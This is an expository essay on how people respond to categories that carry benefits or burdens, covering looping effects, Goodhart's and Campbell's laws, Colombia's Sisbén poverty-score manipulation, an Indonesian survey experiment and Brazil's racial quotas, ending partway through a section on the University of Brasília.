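# How people present themselves to fit categories that carry consequences

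## How attaching consequences to a category changes behaviour

A cinema sells cheaper tickets to students. The cashier cannot see who is a student, so the manager tells him to ask for a university card, which makes the card worth a few pounds to anyone who can show one. People who own a card start to carry it, and a few people without one start to wonder how they might get one.

A *category with consequences*, such as "student", is a class of people whose members receive a benefit or a burden under some rule. Modern states and companies depend on such categories. A household that counts as poor may receive a cash transfer, a candidate who counts as disabled may get longer to finish an exam, and a visitor who counts as an adult may enter a website closed to teenagers. Poverty, disability and age are hard to observe directly, so whoever applies the rule relies on *signs*. A sign is anything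 that a judge or a classifier observes and takes as evidence of membership, such as an answer on a form, a document, a face or a way of speaking. The people being classified usually know, or can guess, which signs count. This gives them a reason to show those signs, which may make the signs weaker evidence of membership. How much weaker depends on what people do to show them.

### Five responses

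In *real change*, which nobody objects to, the person acquires the quality the rule was meant to pick out. For example, someone enrols at a university partly for the discounts but does study. In *reidentification*, a person to whom more than one label could apply adopts the one that brings the benefit, as when a nurse taking an evening degree course buys cinema tickets as a student. *Selective presentation* means stating only true things but choosing and stressing those that fit the category. A student on a year's leave might show a valid card and not mention the leave. *Manipulation* changes the measured sign but not the underlying quality, as when a man pays the registration fee for a course to get a student card but never attends. A *false claim* is an outright misstatement or forgery, such as a student card made on a home printer.

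Most people would call the forger a cheat and would not blame the person who enrolled and studied. Opinions about the nurse will differ, and they should, because the answer depends on the purpose of the discount. If the manager wants to help people who have little money, the nurse, who earns a full-time salary, is getting a discount that wasn't intended for her. If the manager wants to fill seats on weekday evenings with people who might start coming regularly, she is the ideal customer. Rule-makers often leave their purpose vague, so nobody can say for certain who belongs in the category.

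The cashier cannot tell the five cases apart, because in each one a person stands at the window and holds out a card. The cases differ in the person's history, what he left unsaid, how he thinks of himself and whether he studies, and the cashier has access to none of this. He could ask for a second sign, perhaps a timetable, but that helps only if it is hard to produce without studying. One response can also turn into another, since the man who registered to get the card may wander into a lecture and stay for the degree.

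Someone who has only the totals is no better off. If the number of card-holders rises after the cinema announces its discount, any mixture of the five could have caused the rise, but so could students collecting cards they previously had no reason to collect. These students are *genuine members*, people who have the quality in question whether or not the rule recognises it. A genuine member can also fail the test, as when a student leaves her card at home and has to pay full price.

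### Making up people

Two bodies of thought are relevant to these responses. One, from the philosophy of science, concerns how a classification affects the people it covers. The other, from economics and the evaluation of public programmes, concerns what happens to a statistic once rewards and penalties depend on it.

In *Kinds of People*, a lecture to the British Academy, Hacking (2007) looked back on more than twenty years of philosophical work, which two phrases sum up. "Making up people" means that a new scientific classification creates a new way to be a person. Hacking calls kinds of people "moving targets" because of the second idea, the "looping effect": experts classify people, the people change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification, which no longer fits.

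The first example was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, similar to some that doctors had discussed a century earlier and then largely forgotten. A few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis, and more and more unhappy people began to show the symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen. Therapists had come to see drawing out more "alters" as part of their job, and the stranger symptoms became part of the standard list, so doctors expected more from the next patient. Psychiatrists settled on a cause, sexual abuse in early childhood that the patient had repressed. Television talk shows helped to spread the theory until nearly everyone believed it, and patients recovered memories that fit it. In 1983 Hacking confidently said there would never be "split bars" for multiples as there were gay bars,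 but by 1991 he had been to one.

Psychiatrists later renamed multiple personality disorder "dissociative identity disorder" and stopped expecting patients to have several wholly distinct personalities, and patients stopped arriving with them. Symptoms had increased as psychiatrists came to expect them and declined when they no longer did, which is probably the most persuasive detail in the account. But the account is still a historian's reconstruction. Therapists who look for alternate personalities will also count more of them, so it is hard to separate a change in the patients from a change in what their doctors noticed and recorded.

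Hacking thought it was pointless to ask whether patients with multiple personalities were pretending. He made the narrower claim that in 1955 people did not experience themselves as multiple personalities or deal with their families and employers in that way, and that by 1985 some did. Believers in the diagnosis and sceptics can both accept this, though both would deny that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Believers think the multiples of 1955 went undiagnosed, while sceptics think there were no real ones in 1985 either. Hacking's claim can be true without anyone lying, because the patients were already unhappy and the diagnosis gave them a way to experience that unhappiness and describe it to a doctor.

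Hacking listed five elements that interact when a classification changes people: the classification itself, the people classified, the institutions (clinics, professional societies, talk shows), the knowledge that circulates about the people, and the experts who produce and apply that knowledge. "Knowledge" here includes beliefs that later turn out to be badly wrong, since those change people just as much. Experts also disagree with one another. When a patient told one Ontario doctor that she had multiple personality, he asked to see her health insurance card, which had one name and one photograph, and told her that this was the person he was treating. A patient he convinced would very probably have become a different kind of person than she would have under a doctor who believed in the diagnosis.

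Several philosophers object that looping effects are not unique to people. Tekin, in *The Missing Self in Hacking's Looping Effects*, calls this the parity argument and attributes versions of it to Rachel Cooper, Muhammad Ali Khalidi and others. When doctors classify a microbe as harmful and attack it with drugs, the survivors are resistant, and biologists must revise their description. Legal bans on marijuana have affected the plant's shape. If bacteria and plants also show looping effects, these effects cannot be what separates kinds of people from natural kinds such as gold, and a mental disorder could be a natural kind after all.

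Hacking's early reply, which Tekin quotes, was that a bacillus responds to what people do to it, while a person can respond to what people call her: "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words." Microbes are not aware that anyone has classified them. Cooper answers that awareness is then just one more mechanism, and that many kinds of things are affected by mechanisms that affect nothing else. Hacking had also weakened his own reply by allowing that women refugees who speak no English may take on the characteristics of "women refugees" just because other people classify them that way. He did not explain how this happens, and Tekin suggests that the women adapt to how others treat them. Khalidi took the example as an admission that awareness is not necessary. By the time the British Academy published the lecture, in 2007, Hacking had abandoned the whole contrast between human and natural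 kinds because he thought natural kinds were not a well-defined class.

Tekin keeps the contrast but thinks that Hacking never explained what about the self makes it respond to a label. Tekin gives the example of Karl, a doctoral student in music who is diagnosed with schizophrenia. Karl reads that some patients neglect their hygiene, and begins to wash so much that he annoys his roommates. He keeps his hands in his pockets because the medication makes them shake. He avoids public places after people stare at him for talking to himself. His behaviour thus changes because of what he has learned about the label, the treatment, and the illness together with other people's reactions to it. In most real patients, nobody could separate these causes so clearly.

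Karl's case is more relevant than the microbes to the study of rules that carry consequences, because bacteria may loop but don't know the eligibility criteria. The difficulty of separating causes still applies. When a label brings money or extra time, a person who behaves differently afterwards may be responding to the label, to the benefit, or to the condition that led to the label.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

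In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart considered what happens when a government finds a stable relation in past data and tries to use it to control the economy. He wrote: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the broader version, which most people know as *Goodhart's law*, its usual wording in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

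Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar idea independently. Early versions of his law date from 1969, and the standard version from 1976. Campbell wrote that the more officials rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will suffer from "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." His law goes further than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the activity being measured as well as to the indicator.

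Campbell gives the example of police forces whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise that share by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Plea bargaining could also raise it, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, on whose research Campbell drew, believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. In Texarkana, a school programme paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on it. They argued in their defence that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

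Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census. Officials took elaborate precautions against fraud in voting and very few in census-taking, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, whereas hardly any political decisions had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote. He rightly called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", but the comparison suggests that the pressure to distort a sign comes from what people stand to gain by it, and that precautions may not be enough to offset that pressure.

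A measure that becomes a target gets less reliable to the extent that people manipulate it or lie. If they respond by really changing, it can stay reliable, and the people who made the rule may have wanted that change. The popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is therefore too strong. Suppose a cinema offers a discount to holders of a student card, and 95 of the 100 holders study. If the discount draws in 35 more people who register for the card but never attend lectures, the share who study falls to 95 in 135, about 70 per cent. If those 35 people do attend lectures, the share is 130 in 135, about 96 per cent, and the card is as good a sign of studying as before. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, treats this problem mathematically by studying decision rules whose subjects change their features to get a better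 decision.

### Looping and gaming

Looping, unlike gaming, requires no intention to gain anything. The patients Hacking describes wanted relief from their unhappiness, and many came to believe sincerely in their alters. The Texarkana contractors, by contrast, knew what their pay depended on and acted accordingly. If officials withdraw a reward, people who were gaming the rule have no further reason to continue, but a person who has come to understand herself through a category may keep living in it. A careful interviewer might expose a forger, but someone whose self-understanding has changed will pass, because she is telling the truth as she sees it.

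People can sincerely identify with a category and also seek an advantage from it. Hacking's examples of benign looping include Inuit soapstone carving, which combines traditional practice with shrewd marketing by art dealers and has changed how both outsiders and the Inuit themselves see the Inuit. The carvings are genuine even though somebody gained from the change. The growth in diagnoses that bring extra time in exams is similarly hard to interpret, because the same person may both believe the diagnosis and want the extra time.

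### Self-fulfilling categories

A category can also produce the facts that seem to justify it. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) defines such a prophecy as "a *false* definition of the situation" that calls forth "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". In Merton's parable, set in 1932, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent and queue to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. Depositors who predict a bank's failure can cause it, whereas astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit.

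Merton's main concern was race, and one of his cases involves a category that carries a burden. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who had no jobs and could not join the unions took work from employers whose regular staff were on strike. They had no wish to fit the category, but with the unions closed to them, few other employers would hire them. Unionists could then cite the strikebreaking as support for their claim. But in industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared, which is good evidence that the exclusion had produced the strikebreaking.

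Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, narrows the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy with two conditions. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must mistake the order of events, thinking the belief describes something that was already true. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do the same, but the convention does not qualify because they know this is the reason. Biggs also doubts one of Merton's other examples, the poor schooling of Black children. White officials said that Black children were less able and spent less on them. If those officials would not have paid for equal schools even had they come to believe in equal ability, their belief was a rationalisation for hatred and fear rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

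The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found both self-fulfilling prophecy and gaming in American law schools. For a study published in 2007, they interviewed administrators and professors at high- and low-ranked schools at length to learn how people there responded to the annual ranking by *U.S. News & World Report*. The magazine combined several figures into one score, including entering students' test scores, graduates' success in finding jobs, and the school's reputation among academics and lawyers who answered a survey.

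To improve their place in the magazine's ranking, schools moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Careers offices spent time tracking down graduates whose employment they could report. Some schools placed students with weaker scores in part-time programmes, because the magazine then counted only full-time students' scores. Others sent glossy brochures to people who might fill in the reputation survey. Better careers advice would be real change and the part-time places are manipulation, but much of the rest falls in between. For example, a school that uses scholarships to attract applicants with high test scores does end up with students who score higher, but it isn't necessarily a better school.

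Over a few years, small differences in rank became real differences in students, reputation and funds. One school might land four places below another of much the same quality. Sauder told the Obermann Center (2013), a research centre at the University of Iowa, that such a drop is "a statistical variation, not a matter of change in quality", and that students and donors do not understand this. Some of the strongest applicants therefore choose the higher school, and the next year's entering classes really do differ. Academics who know little about either school recall the old ranking when they fill in the new reputation survey, and university leaders consult the ranking when they divide up money.

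This meets both of Biggs's conditions. Applicants and donors mistake the ranking for a report of existing quality. Many deans do not make this mistake, but they cannot ignore the ranking without losing applicants to schools whose deans follow it. Interviews are good evidence of what administrators did and why. They are weaker evidence of how much of the later difference between two schools the ranking caused, because schools also rise and decline for other reasons.

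### Questions to ask of any such category

Law schools can hire staff to manage the signs they are judged by, but a person applying for a benefit or for asylum usually cannot. It therefore makes sense to ask first who is performing, and whether they do it alone or with help from a lawyer, a doctor or an official who shares their interest. The next question is which signs count, and whether the people under the rule know which ones. A secret criterion is harder to game, but people will act on their guesses about it, which may be wrong.

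How hard a sign is to produce matters as much as its value. A sign separates members from non-members best when it is easy for genuine members to produce and hard for everyone else. Many signs are easier for non-members, since a practised liar may tell a smoother story than someone who is frightened or ashamed. The outcome also depends on who judges. The Ontario doctor and a believer in multiple personality would have reached opposite conclusions about the same patient, and a machine that reads faces or forms will make its own pattern of mistakes. When officials demand another document to stop the man with the unused registration, genuine students must produce it too, and some will not have it with them.

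## Colombia's poverty score and the families just below the cutoff

Where most people work informally, few families have a payslip to show what they earn, so many governments use a *proxy-means test* to identify poor families for aid. Interviewers go door to door asking about things that tend to go with income, such as what the floor is made of, and officials combine the answers into an estimate of how poor each family is. In 1994 Colombia began a very large test of this kind called Sisbén, from the Spanish for "system of beneficiary selection". The first version ran until 2003. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined its urban records, which cover about 18 million people, roughly 40 per cent of the population.

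### From answers to a score

The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the computer program that calculated the scores. Municipal officials ran the interviews, chose when to hold them and processed the answers locally.

A family's score was the sum of fixed points for its answers to about 24 questions, and ran from 0 for the poorest to 100 for the richest. Camacho and Conover reproduce the points in the web appendix to the published article. A dirt floor added nothing, a cement floor 3.70 points and a marble one 6.89. A highest earner who had never been to school added nothing, while one with a completed degree added 11.55. Income per head could add as much as 13.74, more than any other answer, although it was one of the easiest to misstate.

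In an invented example, two working parents live in three rooms with their two young children. The mother, a street vendor, earns more than the father.

| Part of the score | The family's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education and work | Mother finished primary school; adults average four to five years of schooling; she is self-employed without social security | 6.44 |
| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, cement floor, up to three basic appliances | 17.35 |
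| Family and income | Two children, two earners, three rooms for four people, income per head 0.15 to 0.25 of the minimum wage | 6.13 |
| Utilities | Piped water, toilet connected to the sewer, refuse collection | 17.36 |
| Total | | 47.28 |

The *threshold*, the score at which the decision switched, was 47 for urban families. A family at or below it could get subsidised public health insurance, and after 2002 several other programmes also used the score, including housing improvement, food for the elderly and education subsidies. The invented family misses the threshold by about a quarter of a point. If the interviewer had recorded its income per head as below 0.15 of the minimum wage, its score would have been 46.43. A real improvement in living conditions could also make a family ineligible. A family with a score of 45 that laid cement over its dirt floor would have moved above the threshold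 at its next interview.

People with scores near 47 were poor by most standards. In a 1993 household survey, adults with that score averaged 4.8 years of schooling, and income per head was about 49 US dollars a month. Income was 36 dollars for people with scores up to 25, and 682 dollars for those at 75 or more.

### Interviews before elections

In the early years, many Colombians believed that the interview itself qualified them for benefits, and mayors had little reason to correct them. The number of interviews rose sharply around these early mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. There are no obvious peaks after 1998.

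Camacho and Conover call this behaviour strategic but not necessarily corrupt, which seems fair. A family interviewed in October was as poor as it would have been in March, and its answers could all be true. The mayor gained some gratitude from voters around election time.

### The jump at 47

Sometime after July 1997, the National Planning Department (DNP), which designed Sisbén, explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years.

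*Bunching* is an unusual concentration of cases on the favourable side of a threshold. To see why it is suspicious, suppose a town's scores are rounded up to whole numbers and families scoring 47 or below are eligible. If nobody has interfered with the scores, the number of families at neighbouring scores should be similar, since families on either side of the cutoff differ only in a small detail such as a ceiling. Now suppose a clerk lowers the scores of 300 families from 48 to 47.

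| Score, rounded up | Families before | Families after |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 47 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 48 | 990 | 690 |

The counts at 47 and 48 differ by 10 before the clerk's intervention and by 610 afterwards. With counts of this size, chance would typically produce a difference of about 45. A *density test* makes the same comparison with more data. The researcher fits one curve to the counts below the threshold and another to the counts above it, extends both to the threshold, and checks whether the gap between them is larger than chance would explain.

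The test cannot show who changed the families' scores, and it misses families whose scores were moved well below the threshold. If a clerk gave all 300 families a score of 31, the distribution would have a bump at 31 and only a modest gap at 48. To detect that kind of cheating, researchers have to look at the answers themselves.

### Copied answers

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, and the recalculated scores showed the same jump at 47. So whoever lowered the scores had mostly changed the answers and let the program calculate the scores from them.

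A few municipalities were less careful. Four, all in one department (Colombia's equivalent of a province), recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced. Those scores averaged 20, and all were below the threshold. Many municipalities also entered the wrong minimum wage, which could make families look poorer, but this may often have been an honest mistake.

Camacho and Conover found the largest group of suspicious records by looking for families whose four component scores exactly matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. They flagged the places and months where such matches were most common. These records covered about 415,000 people, 97 per cent of whom scored below 47. In the 1993 survey, where no benefit depended on the answers, only 50 per cent of people did. About 91 per cent of the flagged people were interviewed after 1997.

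Some of these matches are probably innocent, because poor families on one street often live in similar houses and have had similar schooling. But that cannot explain the worst case, in which one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods but were all recorded as having the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31. The records also name the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk for every interview. To enter them all that day, even working all 24 hours, the clerk would have had about two seconds per person.

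### Rival explanations

Camacho and Conover checked whether the formula itself, rather than cheating, could explain the jump by producing more scores just below 47 than just above it. The questions allow about 16 billion combinations of answers. They counted how many lead to each score and found a smooth curve with no jump at 47 or anywhere else.

The lower scores in the years after 1999 could also reflect a real rise in poverty, since the economy shrank by 4.2 per cent that year. To check this, Camacho and Conover calculated the score for families in national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. None of the surveys shows a jump. By 2003 the Sisbén scores had shifted towards the poor end, but the survey suggested that people were slightly better off overall than in 1993.

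Interviews do not seem to have shifted towards poorer neighbourhoods or municipalities, as they should have if officials had become better at finding poor areas. Within municipalities, the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed roughly constant apart from the election peaks, and the municipalities that interviewed later were no poorer than those that went first. In one large municipality with a clear jump after 1998, Camacho and Conover used the 1993 population census to compare the blocks that interviewers visited before and after that year, and the later blocks did not look worse off.

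These checks matter less than the shape of the curve. A recession or better targeting would shift the whole distribution to the left, but it is hard to see why either would create a sharp drop exactly at the cutoff for health insurance. The timing is somewhat weaker evidence, because the formula's release has no exact date and voters were learning in the same years that they needed a low score as well as an interview. Officials may have started cheating partly because knowing the formula made it possible, and partly because voters had begun to ask for low scores as well as interviews.

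### Mayors and voters

Camacho and Conover describe the mayor's choice with a small model. The mayor can win votes by holding interviews before an election or by lowering scores, and each has a cost. For lowering scores, the best choice is

p = ψφRb(1 − F) / c

Here p is the share of people above the threshold whose scores the mayor lowers, R is what winning is worth to him, b is what eligibility is worth to a voter, and F is the share of people already below the threshold. φ and ψ are larger when voters' preferences are less spread out, in which case a favour of a given size changes the result more often. The downside of cheating for the mayor is c, which reflects mainly the risk that somebody notices. The model predicts more cheating where elections are close and less where people are watching. Knowing the formula makes c smaller, because an official no longer has to guess which answers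 will produce an eligible score.

To test the first prediction, Camacho and Conover compared each municipality with itself across the election years 1997, 2000 and 2003, measuring the jump in the six months before each vote. They used the previous election's winning margin to estimate how close the next election would be, because cheating might alter the next result. When that margin was about 18 percentage points narrower, the jump was 0.18 of a standard deviation larger. The link disappeared when they measured the jump in the six months before the campaign, or in the same months a year earlier. These checks make it much less likely that close elections and low scores merely happen to occur in the same sort of town.

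The evidence on monitoring is weaker. In the final estimates, the jump was 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations smaller in municipalities with one standard deviation more community organisations, and the figures for newspaper circulation were about the same size. These estimates compare towns that also differ in many other ways, and the circulation data come from 2004, after the first Sisbén had ended.

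Colombian mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party and run again later. One way a mayor could make voters keep their side of the bargain, despite the secret ballot, was to delay their insurance. After the interview, a family still had to receive a card and enrol, and officials could hold up either step.

In most of this evidence, officials made the false claims of poverty, and the families concerned may not have known. Officials could lower the score of a household that had answered every question truthfully years before. Camacho and Conover also mention families who hid or moved their possessions, and others who borrowed and lent children for the interview. An extra child would have lowered the family's income per head and made its rooms look more crowded. But these are anecdotes, and tricks by separate families would be unlikely to produce 45,000 identical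 records. In their 2011 article, Camacho and Conover describe a change from strategic behaviour by some local politicians to corruption.

By a rough calculation, about three million people had their scores lowered between 1994 and 2003, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified, and their benefits came to about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover ask whether this was necessarily bad, since officials lowered scores and did not raise them. It is hard to object strongly if a mayor helped the street vendor at 47.28, but if he helped better-off supporters, they took money that could have gone to poorer people. The scores alone cannot show which happened more often, because these people's recorded answers are false.

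### Televisions in Indonesia

Families can also present themselves to fit a category, and an experiment in Indonesia tested whether they do so when they don't know the formula. The Indonesian government interviews about 25 million households every three or four years and uses a secret formula to decide who is eligible for aid. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) persuaded the government to vary two questions at random among the country's 34 provinces in 2015. Interviewers in some provinces asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and those in the others asked how many rooms the house had. A second pair of questions was about mobile-phone SIM cards and modern toilets.

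The new questions did not affect who received aid, but households did not know that. They had good reason to think that owning a television might count against them, now and at the next census. A family might therefore hide its television, which would be a false claim, or decide not to buy one, which would be manipulation because its income would not have changed.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked households everywhere about all four items. In the provinces with the television question, the share of households reporting a flat-screen television was 1.7 percentage points lower than in other provinces. This was a fall of about 15 per cent, since only about 11 per cent of households reported one. A year later the difference had gone. Questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect at any point. A television is easier to hide than a toilet, and Banerjee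 and colleagues calculate that denying having a television would have improved a household's chances more than lying about any of the other three items.

Purchases did not change. Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures for large flat-screen televisions from a market research firm that covered 85 to 90 per cent of the market. If the decline in the survey had been real, sales in those provinces would have fallen by 61 per cent, but the figures rule out a fall of more than about 4 per cent. At least 96 per cent of the apparent decline was therefore a change in what people told interviewers.

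The national survey had no connection with benefits, so the families who denied owning a television gained nothing by it. Governments use such surveys to calculate poverty rates, and a question used to target benefits can apparently bias them for a while. The Colombian study treats the answers to the household surveys of 1997 and 2003 as honest. If some of those respondents also made themselves look poorer, fewer families were truly eligible than the surveys suggest, and the estimate of three million is, if anything, too small. Such misreporting would not explain the jump at 47, because people who don't know the formula cannot aim for a particular score.

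### Keeping the formula secret

In 2003, Colombia replaced the first Sisbén with a second version, whose formula it kept secret. Researchers at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá described the other changes in an April 2010 policy note. The designers dropped income per head, which was easy to manipulate, and gave the most weight to the home's official stratum, a rating from 1 to 6 that Colombian authorities give to neighbourhoods. The government also set guidelines for interviews during election campaigns and built a central database with more checks.

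After nearly seven years the note's judgement was that the second version had held up better, although the stratum had begun to show signs of manipulation too. So secrecy had not stopped people from working out which answer mattered most. Nor is it possible to say how much of the improvement secrecy produced, because it arrived together with the new questions and the tighter controls. The researchers themselves put most weight on changing the index regularly, since politicians, interviewers, clerks and applicants all learn to get round a formula with time. (A later section describes an experiment in Kenya that measured the cost of disclosing a rule directly.)

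The events of 1997 are also a weaker argument for hiding the formula from applicants than they first appear. The DNP gave the formula to the municipal officials who processed the answers. These officials could change any answer, and many of them worked for a mayor who wanted votes. A street vendor with the same pamphlet could have lied about her income, but an interviewer in her home would have seen what her floor was made of. It was most important to keep the formula from officials, but it is hard to do that without also keeping it from everyone else.

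The third version followed in 2011, according to the DNP's timeline. It replaced the stratum with other indicators and let each programme choose its own threshold, so no single cutoff mattered as much as 47 had. Interviewers visited homes for the fourth version between 2017 and 2020, and it came into force in March 2021, according to slides by Pabon of the DNP. It replaced the score from 0 to 100 with four groups, from A for the poorest to D, each divided into numbered subgroups such as A1 or B7. Families can look up their subgroup and programmes use it as a threshold, so a family can still tell roughly how close it is to qualifying. Interviewers now record answers on mobile devices and scan identity documents, and municipalities report changes to a central database every day, according to slides from the DNP (2021). These controls directly constrain the officials who had done most of the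 cheating, and they would work equally well if the formula were published.

The lack of openness has harmed applicants in several ways. In September 2020 a group of women asked the government to include them in Ingreso Solidario, an emergency cash payment, and to give reasons for its decision. Some had Sisbén scores above 30, which they said did not reflect their situation. They had received no answer when they went to court in October, complaining of a lack of publicity, transparency and clarity. The Constitutional Court recounts the case in *Sentencia T-159/23* (2023). The payment programme was partly at fault, since Sisbén only classifies families and each programme selects its own beneficiaries, which leaves applicants with two decisions they cannot inspect.

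In another case published by Colombia's judiciary, the Rama Judicial, a municipal Sisbén office said it could not certify what Sisbén's third version had recorded about a family. The DNP had deactivated the old databases, and nobody could compare the old scores with the new groups. A person who lost a benefit in the change would have found it hard to show that their household's situation had not improved.

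*El SISBÉN IV, ciudadanía y redes sociales* (2022), by the Colombian digital rights foundation Karisma and sociology students at the Universidad del Rosario, describes applicants' confusion under the fourth version of Sisbén and the tactics they used to find out how it worked. Elsewhere, Karisma objects to checking people's answers against other official records, which it thinks treats the poor as likely frauds. It also argues that the system looks for an "abstract poor person" and misses forms of hardship other than low income. The complaint about checks is understandable, but these checks may also protect honest applicants from dishonest officials, and the first Sisbén would have benefited from more of them.

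Keeping the formula secret also doesn't help the family with the dirt floor, who may lose a benefit by improving their home whether or not they know how the score is calculated. In 2026 the Senate was considering a bill to set special rules for reclassifying such families, to protect gradual improvements in their living conditions. The Gaceta del Congreso (2026) printed the equality ministry's opinion on the bill that April.

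By then the government was preparing a larger change, a Universal Income Register (RUI) that would classify people by their actual incomes. Sisbén would remain as a way of collecting information for it (El País, *¿Se acaba el Sisbén?*, 2026). The change was due to begin in July 2026, but the government moved the start to 1 August (Pulzo, *Atención beneficiarios del Sisbén*, 2026). In September, after thousands of complaints, it also postponed the end of Sisbén (Pulzo, *¿El Sisbén sigue en pie?*, 2026). The transition was still under way in October (Ojeda, *Sisbén*, 2026). The designers of Sisbén's second version had dropped income because it was so easy to misstate. A street vendor without a payslip can still easily misstate hers, unless the register can draw on records that neither she nor the mayor's office fills in.

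## Racial quotas in Brazil and the panels that check applicants' appearance

Brazil reserves university places and public jobs on the basis of skin colour. Skin colour is as visible as the flooring a Sisbén interviewer could see in a family's home, but two Brazilians may describe the same person's colour differently. At first, most universities accepted the applicant's own answer without checking it.

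### Five answers to one question

Brazil's statistics institute, the IBGE, asks people for their "colour or race" and offers five answers: *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown), *amarela* (yellow, for people of East Asian descent) and *indígena* (indigenous). The specialists interviewed in Senado Notícias' *Autodeclaração racial revela preconceitos e combate desigualdades* (2026) think the classification is necessary because it helps map social inequality. Black and brown people number 112.7 million, about 55 per cent of the population, according to *Affirmative action changes "face of Brazil's universities," study says* (Vieira, 2025). Officials often group them together as *negros*.

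The word *pardo* (brown) covers some people whom strangers take for black and others whom they take for white. Moraes Silva, Toste Daflon and Giraut (2023), in *Seeing Race Like a State*, note that the share of Brazilians choosing it doubled from 21 per cent in 1940 to 43 per cent in 2010, in a country that had long encouraged people to think of themselves as mixed. Many *pardos* do not consider themselves *negros*. When survey experiments by the sociologist Stanley Bailey made people choose between "white" and "*negro*", only half of those who had called themselves brown chose "*negro*". That share rose significantly when the questionnaire began by mentioning racial quotas, even though the answers could not get anyone a quota place.

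Other people's judgements of race vary too. Almost all Brazilian employers must report their workers' race, and some workers' recorded race changes when they change jobs. *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* (Zeidan, Almeida and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of these records in which workers whose new employer reclassified them as white gained 1.7 per cent in wages on average, and workers reclassified the other way lost 2.1 per cent. This may be discrimination, or better-paid workers may look whiter to the person filling in the form. The paper also describes an experiment in which white Brazilians judged photographs and perceived successful black people as whiter.

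Brazilians were changing how they described their race long before universities had racial quotas. *Raça e cor no Brasil contemporâneo, oportunismo político e tendência histórica* examines official figures from 1872 to 2022 and attributes the main trends to people reclassifying themselves. Until the 1960s, the shift was towards white. Since 1991, the black and brown groups have grown steadily and the white group has shrunk. The state of Rio de Janeiro introduced the first racial quotas for universities in 2001, so quotas cannot have started this trend, and a study of their effects has to separate those effects from the existing trend.

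### What the laws reserve

The Presidência da República's *Lei nº 12.711, de 29 de agosto de 2012* (2012), as Congress amended it in 2023 and 2024, requires each federal university to reserve at least half of the places in every course for students who did all their secondary schooling in public schools. (Most middle-class Brazilians go to private ones.) Half of the reserved places go to students from families with an income per person of no more than one minimum wage. The share of reserved places for black, brown and indigenous students must at least match their share of the state's population. The law also covers disabled students and *quilombolas*, members of communities with a presumed black ancestry and a history of their own.

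A hypothetical course with 100 places, in a state where 60 per cent of people are black, brown or indigenous, would reserve 50 places for public-school students. Half of those would be for students from poorer families. In each half, at least 15 of the 25 places would be for black, brown or indigenous students, making at least 30 in all. Since 2023, applicants have competed for the open places first, and only those whose marks are too low for an open place then compete for a reserved one.

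The racial quota for federal jobs is broader than the one for federal universities because it has no test of schooling or income. A wealthy applicant from a private school who counts as brown can use the job quota but not the university one. *Lei nº 12.990, de 9 de junho de 2014* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2014) reserved 20 per cent of federal vacancies for *negros*. *Lei nº 15.142, de 3 de junho de 2025* (Presidência da República, 2025) replaced it in June 2025 and raised the share to 30 per cent, which the government divides into 25 per cent for *negros*, 3 per cent for indigenous people and 2 per cent for *quilombolas*.

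### What changed at the University of Brasília

In 2004 the University of Brasília became the first federal university with a racial quota, reserving 20 per cent of its places for applicants who identified as black. The university had no school or income test, so an applicant's race mattered more than it does under the current law.

*Using Brazil's Racial Continuum to Examine the Short-Term Effects of Affirmative Action* (Francis and Tannuri-Pianto, 2012) compared two rounds of admissions before the quota with three after it. The researchers had the university's records for about 24,000 applicants and interviewed more than 2,000 students. To measure skin tone, they photographed more than 700 students and had a panel of Brazilians rate each face from 1 (lightest) to 7 (darkest), according to Emory University's *Analysis finds benefits to racial quotas in Brazilian higher education* (2012).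 These ratings did not depend on what the students called themselves.

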